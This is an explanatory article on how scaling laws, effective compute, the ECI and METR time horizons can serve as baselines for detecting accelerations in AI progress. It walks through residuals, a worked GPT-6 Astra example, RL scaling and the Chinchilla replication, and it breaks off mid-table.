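# Scaling laws and efficiency trends as baselines for detecting divergence among AI indicators

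## What a baseline is and how it decides whether an alarm sounds

An AI indicator is a number that researchers track over time to judge how artificial intelligence is developing. Some indicators describe what goes into a model, such as how much computation its developer used to train it. Others describe the result, such as how many errors the model makes, how it scores on tests, how long a task it can finish, and how much a given level of performance costs. These quantities depend on one another, so they tend to move together. For example, models trained with more computation usually score better on tests.

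A divergence alarm is a rule for deciding when indicators have stopped moving together as expected. One reason to want such a rule is that AI systems may take over much of AI research, and progress may then speed up sharply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind one of the indicators described below, presents detecting rapid accelerations as one use of its method. But the alarm compares what happened with what someone expected, so a mistaken expectation can set it off when nothing has changed or keep it silent when something has.

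### Four indicators

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many developers do not publish these figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a tenfold range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

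Loss is a model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gave the right token a probability of one, the loss is zero.

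The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models approach full marks, and the ECI gets around this by linking easy and hard benchmarks through the models that took both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, which comes from educational testing:

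expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch's table, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement would therefore look much larger to someone watching only ARC-AGI than to someone watching only WeirdML.

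The zero point and units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The calculation uses only benchmark results, not release dates or compute figures, so if a baseline built from the index shows a steady relationship between the ECI and time, that relationship comes from the data rather than from how the index is calculated.

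A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates these horizons. In METR's original series, which Epoch AI reproduces, the horizon is about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR has since revised its task suite and its estimates, so the comparisons below use only the original series.

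### Why the charts use logarithmic scales

Between GPT-2 and GPT-5, estimated training compute grew about 35,000-fold and the time horizon more than 3,000-fold. On a linear axis long enough to include GPT-5, almost every earlier model would appear close to zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal distances, so the step from one minute to two minutes takes up as much space as the step from one hour to two hours.

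A logarithmic axis also suits baselines because it turns a quantity that doubles at regular intervals into a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew about 26-fold, or 4.7 doublings, in 877 days, which is one doubling every 187 days. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If loss = a × compute^(−b), then log loss = log a − b × log compute, a line with slope −b. Two numbers define a straight line, and departures from it are easy to see. The distance from the line corresponds to a ratio, so a model with twice the predicted horizon sits one doubling above the line, whether the prediction was a minute or ten hours.

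Charts of the ECI are the exception and normally use a linear axis. In the formula above, each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so the index already behaves rather like a logarithm. Epoch AI noted that a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

### Why "diverge" needs an expected relationship

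From GPT-4 to GPT-5, Epoch's estimates of training compute rose about threefold while the time horizon rose 26-fold. We cannot tell from a chart alone whether the two indicators have diverged in any useful sense, because that depends on how much the horizon should have grown with a threefold increase in compute and two and a half years of better training methods. The 26-fold increase is nothing unusual if that is what we should have expected, but it needs explaining if we should have expected a fivefold one.

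A baseline is the expected relationship between indicators, or between an indicator and time. The residual is the observed value minus the value the baseline predicts. A divergence is a residual, or a change in slope, larger than the baseline's uncertainty can explain.

Epoch's rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon can serve as a rough baseline between the two indicators. In Epoch's dataset, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. By the rule, this gap of 24.2 points predicts 4.8 doublings, and 4.7 were observed. Such close agreement is to be expected, since the rule summarises data of this kind.

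Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the rule less well. Its June 2025 version scores 146.2 on the ECI, 3.8 points below GPT-5, so the rule predicts a horizon of about 81 minutes. METR measured 39 minutes, a residual of about one doubling below the baseline. The model may be weaker at long tasks than its test scores suggest, 5 points per doubling may be only approximately right, or one of the two measurements may be off. METR's interval for the model runs from 19 to 70 minutes, which excludes 81. But the ECI score is also uncertain, and at the lower end of its interval (143.7) the predicted horizon is 57 minutes, which is within METR's range. An alarm that ignored the uncertainty in the ECI would therefore have sounded here, though probably not if it had allowed for that uncertainty.

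### One residual, three causes

The Gemini case is an instance of an identity that holds for any baseline:

residual = real change + baseline error + measurement error

The identity follows from splitting the gap between observation and prediction at two intermediate values that nobody can see directly. One is the model's true value. The other is the value the model would have had if the underlying relationship had stayed the same. Each term is then a difference:

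- real change = the true value minus the value under an unchanged relationship
- baseline error = the value under an unchanged relationship minus the value the baseline predicts
- measurement error = the observed value minus the true value

The three add up to the observed value minus the predicted one, because the unseen values cancel. Baseline error is positive when the baseline is too low. It includes the ordinary scatter of individual models around the trend line, because even a perfect line describes only a typical model.

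An observer knows only the residual on the left-hand side. A residual of +8 could be 8 points of real change, a baseline that is 8 points too low, or any mixture that adds up to 8. The terms can also cancel. A real change of +3 and a baseline error of −3 give a residual of zero, so the observer sees nothing to report. The residual alone doesn't show the size of each term, so the observer needs other evidence about the size of the two errors.

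### GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an ECI of 150.0. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, began rolling out 392 days (about 1.07 years) later, on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI's page on the model that month listed its ECI as 167. Was a gain of 17 points in that time unusual?

Epoch AI offers two rates to compare it with. It fitted two joined straight lines to the record-setting scores of models released up to December 2025 and found that the best ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a later analysis, on data as of 1 September 2026, it divided the models by type instead and found a rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 for the models that came before them. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 and adding 1.07 years of growth at each rate gives the following.

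| Baseline slope | Expected ECI, 3 September 2026 | Residual for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 156.4 | +10.6 |
| 8 points a year (before April 2024) | 158.6 | +8.4 |
| 14 points a year (reasoning models) | 165.0 | +2.0 |
| 15 points a year (after April 2024) | 166.1 | +0.9 |

Astra's score is the same in every row, and only the baseline changes. Its gain is an anomaly if the expected gain is 8 points a year, because it is double that amount, but it is on trend if the expected gain is 15.

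The slopes are estimates. Epoch's 90% range for the earlier slope is 6 to 11 points a year, which puts Astra's residual between +10.6 and +5.2. The range for the later slope is 13 to 18 points a year, which puts the residual between +3.0 and −2.3, so Astra could be above or below the later baseline. Epoch's forecast for that date from the reasoning-model trend, made without Astra, was 165.3, and Astra's score falls within the 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8.

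The residual also depends on the starting point. GPT-5 lies almost exactly on Epoch's reasoning-model trend line, but GPT-5 Pro, released two months later, scored 150.3 and lies about two points below it. Someone who measured from GPT-5 Pro at the same 15 points a year would expect 163.9 and report a residual of +3.1, more than three times the residual measured from GPT-5.

Measurement error is smaller than the gap between the two slopes' predictions, but large enough to account for a residual of +0.9. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes its score at 150. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scores 161.6 with a 90% interval of 158.9 to 164.7, or about 3 points either way. If Astra's score is about as uncertain, its residual of +0.9 is indistinguishable from zero, but its residual against the older slope would still be between 5 and 6 points at the bottom of the interval.

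Scores also shift between editions of the index. Epoch fits all models jointly, so new results for one model can move the others a little. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 in the analysis ending in December 2025 to 153.1 in the later one, o3-pro fell from 148.8 to 147.5, and o4-mini rose from 144.9 to 146.4. The larger shifts among recent leading models are typically about a point. Weak older models can move much further (LLaMA-7B rose by 4.5 points), partly because the earlier analysis included models under looser rules. A one-point downward revision to Astra would leave it at +7.4 against the older slope and −0.1 against the newer one.

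Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the residual exceeds 5 points, a threshold chosen only for illustration. With the slope of 8, the residual is +8.4, so the alarm sounds. Suppose also that the true rate has been a steady 15 points a year since April 2024. That rate would put Astra at 166.1, 7.5 points above the old baseline for that date. The outdated slope then accounts for 7.5 points of the residual, and scatter or measurement error accounts for the other 0.9. None of it comes from real change since GPT-5. This is a false alarm, which is an alarm raised when the underlying relationship has not changed.

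That verdict depends on which change the alarm is meant to detect. For someone asking whether progress is still faster than it was before April 2024, the same +8.4 reflects a real change, and the alarm is correct. The builder therefore has to say which period's relationship the baseline represents, or nobody can tell afterwards whether the alarm was false.

With the slope of 15 the alarm stays silent, which can also be a mistake. Suppose the true rate up to GPT-5 was 13 points a year, the low end of Epoch's range, and that progress then sped up by about a fifth, to 16. Without the speed-up, Astra would have scored 164.0. The real change is +3.0 and the baseline error is −2.1, because the baseline was too high, so the observer sees only their sum, +0.9. A real change in the relationship that raises no alarm, like this one, is called a missed change. Lowering the threshold to 2 points would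 have caught it only with the correct slope of 13.

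## Choosing the expected relationship and checking that its inputs can be observed

Each baseline applied to GPT-6 Astra predicted its score from its release date. A baseline could instead predict the score from inputs such as training compute, the efficiency of the training methods or the price of running the model. This choice determines which events can set off the alarm, so it comes before any curve-fitting.

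### What each kind of baseline detects

A time-based baseline assumes that capability will keep growing at its past rate. It needs only scores and release dates, which are usually public, and an alarm based on it goes off at any speed-up, whatever the cause. In early 2026, for example, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that METR's time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. The cause of the change could not be identified from the dates and horizons alone. The post considered two possible causes, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and models spending more computation on each answer. It predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

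An input-based baseline predicts a model's capability from its inputs, so it triggers an alarm only for progress that those inputs do not explain. Meta's text-only Llama 3 models are well suited to building one. Meta released eight of them within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training methods had little time to improve between releases, so most of the difference in the models' scores should come from compute. The newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used these models to fit a trend line relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute, the compute used in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It then extended the line to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and found that its scores fell on the line or slightly above it. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4, but this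 baseline would not have triggered an alarm, because the extra compute accounted for the improvement.

### Effective compute

Training compute alone is a poor predictor over several years, because methods improve and the same compute buys more capability. Effective compute allows for this. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date, so the growth rates multiply too:

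growth of effective compute = growth of training compute × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a hypothetical index rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. In a normal year, training compute grows fivefold and efficiency doubles, so effective compute grows tenfold and the expected gain is 10 points. If the best score rises by 13 points instead, there is a residual of +3 points to explain.

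If the builder instead decides that efficiency grows fourfold a year, twice the rate first assumed, effective compute grows twentyfold. The base-10 logarithm of 20 is 1.30, so the expected gain is 13 points. The unexplained gain disappears, although neither the score nor the training compute has changed. A twofold error in the annual efficiency rate shifts this baseline by 3 points after one year, 6 after two and 9 after three. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, another forum post, uses annual gains of threefold from better algorithms and 1.4-fold from better hardware. Together, these compound to a tenfold gain about every 1.6 years, even if spending on compute stays flat.

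The same invented index shows how the two kinds of baseline respond to different events.

| What happens in the year | Growth of training compute | Growth of efficiency | Gain in points | Residual from a time trend of 10 points a year | Residual from an input-based baseline that assumes efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 5× | 2× | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers buy more compute | 10× | 2× | 13 | +3 | 0 |
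| Methods improve faster | 5× | 4× | 13 | +3 | +3 |
| Methods improve faster while compute growth slows | 2.5× | 4× | 10 | 0 | +3 |

The time trend gives the same residual for a surge in spending as for a breakthrough in methods. It also misses a breakthrough that coincides with a slowdown in compute. The input-based baseline gets all four years right, but only because the builder assumed the normal rate of efficiency growth and knew the training compute.

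If the alarm is meant to detect AI systems speeding up AI research, the baseline has to assume the historical rate of algorithmic efficiency growth, because faster research would show up largely as faster growth in efficiency. If a builder measured fourfold efficiency growth this year and put that figure into the baseline, the residual would be zero and the alarm would miss the speedup.

### What outsiders know about training compute

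Outsiders do not know the training compute of most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reported that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. It also reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so it does not prove that the same firms became more secretive.

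In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but no one appears to have published a compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026 to check this against.

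People fill some of the gap with guesses. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active for each token, based on the memory of the chips likely to run it. Even a correct guess would not be enough to calculate the training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training on 100 trillion would take about 5 × 10²⁶.

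Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 spans a factor of ten, and uncertainty that large can make an input-based alarm uninformative. Suppose an observer of the invented index knows only that training compute grew between twofold and twentyfold in the year. If efficiency doubled, the expected gain is between 6 and 16 points, so an observed gain of 13 could be anywhere from 7 points above the baseline to 3 points below it.

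Missing figures can also bias the fit. Epoch AI can include a model in its counts of large training runs only if the developer has announced it and there is enough information to estimate its compute. A baseline fitted to such models describes the more open developers. If closed developers have better methods, their models will fall above the baseline, and a lasting difference between open and closed developers will look like a change over time.

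Company totals may be easier to estimate than single training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). These estimates would suit a baseline that relates a company's best score to its total compute, but not one that predicts individual models' scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting of how companies distribute their compute, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. A government with such reports could run an input-based alarm that outsiders lack the data to run.

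### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

An accurate compute figure can still give the wrong expectation. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT had used more than its predecessor. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pretraining compute needed to continue this trend at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 17 times Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.

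A baseline built on training compute alone therefore places GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch attributes this to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until recently, developers used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch estimates that the post-training techniques behind reasoning models, which emerged around September 2024, let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind.

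On the invented index, a tenfold saving is worth 10 points, or a year of normal progress. Epoch describes the tenfold figure as a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies with the benchmark. But even a threefold saving would be worth nearly 5 points, more than the residual in the earlier example. GPT-4.5's position on the Llama trend suggests that the relationship between pretraining and performance still held. The baseline failed for GPT-5 because much of the gain now came from a stage of training that had previously been too small to matter.

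The compute of the largest training runs can be the wrong input for predicting the best models. According to Epoch, that compute grew about fivefold a year in the two and a half years after GPT-4, or 56-fold in total. Most state-of-the-art models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, because the models with the most compute were not always the best. On the invented index, 56-fold growth corresponds to 17.5 points and threefold growth to 4.8. An observer who used the largest runs' growth rate for the prediction would set the baseline almost 13 points too high and could miss a real change of that size.

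It is also unclear exactly what "training compute" includes. Epoch counts only the final training run. If it had included experiments, GPT-5's total would probably have exceeded GPT-4.5's, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A developer may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, similarly separates inference during deployment from inference inside a training programme, because only the second goes into making a new model.

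### Reinforcement learning as a missing input

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model produces several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A pretraining scaling law predicts loss from model size, training data and compute, and has no term for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. It also reports that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord points out that by July 2025 xAI was showing a chart that suggested Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

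A builder could add RL as an input if its returns were predictable. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing this, mostly on maths problems, and found that an S-shaped curve described the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves, C is RL compute and R₀ is the share solved before RL. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and extended to 100,000 closely matched the later results.

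The ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues ran the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, and the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one, but under the fitted curve the old recipe would never reach, say, 0.55, however much compute it had. No efficiency multiplier can represent that gain, so a baseline built on effective compute would leave it in the residual.

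Most RL runs stop well before the ceiling, and over a short range the S-curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both forms to two training runs on the same base model, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended the runs to almost twice the compute, the model trained on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and some coding problems levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overpredicted its scores. For both models, predictions held up better on maths benchmarks than on coding and planning.

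A made-up example shows how quickly the choice of formula starts to matter. In it, the model solves 20% of problems before RL, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1, and the straight line is tangent to the S-curve at its midpoint.

| RL compute relative to the midpoint | S-curve | Straight line | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 2× | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.3 |
| 10× | 56.4% | 63.0% | 6.7 |
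| 100× | 59.6% | 86.1% | 26.4 |

Testing at twice the compute can hardly distinguish the two formulas here, but developers have raised RL compute tenfold between generations. At ten times the compute, someone using the straight line could report a shortfall of nearly 7 points in a model that followed the S-curve exactly.

Pretraining and RL also affect each other. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess-playing language models with up to 1 billion parameters under 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. At a given amount of RL compute, a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance well, and models pretrained on more data improved faster during RL. The best share of compute for RL grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. If the same holds for large commercial models, predicting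 their performance requires knowing how the developer divided training compute between pretraining and RL, as well as the total. The only evidence so far outside chess is a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, which showed a similar pattern.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. A developer can raise a benchmark score without further training by letting a model write a longer chain of reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement this explains. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model that he took to be its base. He plotted the trend in the reasoning model's scores against answer length, then measured how far the base model fell below that trend at the base model's own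 answer length. That gap is the benefit of RL at a fixed answer length, and Ord credited the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at a fixed answer length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

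Including answer length in the baseline would reduce the unexplained gain on GPQA Diamond from 24 points to 9, which is a large difference for an alarm.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest that about half the gain came from each source. They measured the effect of RL by switching off the reasoning model's extended thinking. Ord points out that the model still wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's, so their estimate for RL includes some benefit from length. His correction seems right, but his split is based on only one pair of models. It also assumes that the reasoning model's trend continues in a straight line down to the base model's shorter answers, which he concedes is doubtful where scores are close to zero.

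Ord also argued that RL gives poor returns on compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Developers could afford this while RL was about 1% of the training bill. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps from cheap RL scaling.

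Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make productive use of longer answers, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on slopes read from a handful of points, and better RL methods can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, at much smaller scale than o1, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. Epoch also notes that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible before, which a simple split between gains from RL and gains from inference compute does not capture. As of September 2026, the ECI was still rising at its reasoning-model rate. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but it does not settle the dispute because developers do not publish how much RL or inference compute the newer models use.

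Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objects to treating every increase in inference compute as a way to improve performance. Longer tasks take more work, for people as well as models. Suppose a model spends $10 on a task for which a person would charge $100, and its successor spends $40 on a $400 task. The cost is still 10% of the human price, so Greenblatt would not count this as inference scaling. He would count it if the successor needed $40 for the original $100 task. He suspects that most progress in 2025 resembled the first case, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use made-up data to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence for that suspicion.

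The disagreement depends on costs that outsiders can partly measure. In another essay, Ord himself notes that if agents complete tasks three times longer each year at three times the cost, they stay just as competitive with human workers. His concern is that costs may grow faster than task length. A builder can therefore record the cost of each task alongside the score and compare models at the same fraction of human cost. This would keep longer answers from being mistaken for unexplained progress, without penalizing the model for longer tasks.

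### Matching the baseline to the question

For closed models in 2026, an outsider can observe every input to a time trend but not every input to a baseline built on training compute. It therefore makes sense to use the time trend to detect divergence, then check whether compute growth explains it, assuming first the lowest plausible growth and then the highest. If the residual is positive in both runs, extra training compute is unlikely to explain it. If its sign changes between runs, the observer can report a speed-up but not its cause.

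| Question | Baseline that fits it | Inputs it needs | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up, for any reason? | Capability against time | Scores and release dates | Mistakes extra compute for better methods, and misses better methods when compute growth slows |
| Is pretraining still paying off as expected? | Loss against model size, data and compute | Loss, parameters and training tokens, which closed developers rarely publish | Shows no change when RL or longer answers raise capability |
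| Is progress faster than compute and the usual improvement in methods would explain? | Capability against effective compute | Training compute of each model and a historical rate of efficiency growth | A wrong efficiency rate creates or erases the unexplained gain |
| Is RL still paying off as expected? | Share of problems solved against RL compute, for one base model and recipe | RL compute and scores during training | Formulas that agree on past data give different predictions at ten times the compute |
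| Are models better, or only spending more on each answer? | Capability at a fixed fraction of human cost | Cost per task for the model and for a person | If the builder uses total cost instead, longer tasks look like inference scaling |
| Is a given capability getting cheaper faster than usual? | Price of a fixed capability against time | Prices, tokens per task and scores | A cut in the developer's profit margin looks like a technical gain |

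## Fitting a compute-to-loss scaling law and finding its errors

A scaling law provides the baseline for checking whether pretraining still works as well as expected. Researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their losses and use it to predict a single loss for a much larger pretraining run. When that run ends, the developer can compare the prediction with the actual loss.

The best-known scaling law has been corrected twice. Two teams published conflicting versions in 2020 and 2022, and a 2024 replication found errors in some of the 2022 constants. A test for divergence that used either faulty version as its baseline would have given wrong results for large models.

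### The formula

The usual form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is often called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five symbols from their training runs:

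- E is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A and α describe the penalty for limited size. A sets how large the penalty is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as parameters are added.
- B and β do the same for limited data.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With one published set of constants, its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739, where the second term is the parameter penalty and the third is the data penalty. Ten times as many parameters would cut the parameter penalty to 0.0366. But adding parameters alone could never bring the predicted loss below 1.892, because the data penalty would stay at 0.0752.

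### How the best model size grows with compute

Training compute C is about 6ND, so at a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves the loss as a function of model size alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N and rearranging gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best size, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives two power laws:

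N_best = G(C/6)^a and D_best = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The exponents a and b add up to 1 because the budget must be divided between parameters and tokens. If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data. If a is 0.73, the model should grow 29-fold and the data only 3.5-fold.

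### Two conflicting exponents

The figure of 0.73 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study largely by OpenAI researchers. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most runs had the same length, batch size (the amount of text processed before each update) and schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models.

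Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent in three ways:

- They trained each model size for several different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the lowest point of each curve. This gave a = 0.49.
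- They fitted the full formula to the final losses. This gave a = 0.46.

All three results imply that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. Under the 2020 law, the best model size for this compute budget would be about 820 billion parameters, nearly 12 times Chinchilla's.

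### Where the gap came from

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their result differed from Kaplan's. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for nearly every run, so short runs ended before the learning rate had come down. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this and several other explanations with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's 2020 result, then corrected one choice at a time on two datasets. Each row below keeps the corrections from the rows above, except that the last returns to a constant learning rate.

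| Change to the experiment | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the 2020 set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the training optimizer for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

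The reproduction starts above 0.73 because the 2020 team had adjusted its published figure for batch size. Its unadjusted exponent was 0.88.

The largest correction comes from counting the last layer of a language model, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both model size and compute. The omitted share was about 10% for the larger models in the reproduction but about 90% for the smallest. Leaving it out therefore understated the small models most, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

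During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises to its full value. In the 2020 set-up, this took about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total, so they needed extra tokens just to finish warming up. The batch size was also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates. Learning-rate decay, first suspected as the cause, made little difference, and the last row reaches 0.5 without it.

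Goodness of fit would not have revealed these errors. In the uncorrected reproduction, a straight line explained 99.8% and 99.9% of the variation on the two datasets, yet its slope was wrong by a third of a unit. The training choices had shifted the small models in a regular way, so the points still lay close to a line.

Porian and colleagues used models of up to 901 million parameters, and they note that larger scale reduces all three problems. Their results explain why the two studies disagreed but do not test the law at the size of today's largest models.

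### The replication

A developer can use the correct exponent to decide how large a model to train, but setting an alarm on loss requires all five constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the values that Hoffmann and colleagues had obtained for these constants with their third method.

The replicators did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure that showed each training run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The replicators converted the figure to a format that stores each dot's coordinates and colour, then used the axis labels and colour scale to work out the size, compute and loss. The scale had only 256 colours, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five in which the models had unusually high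 losses and very little training data for their size.

They then fitted the same formula by the same method and got different constants.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
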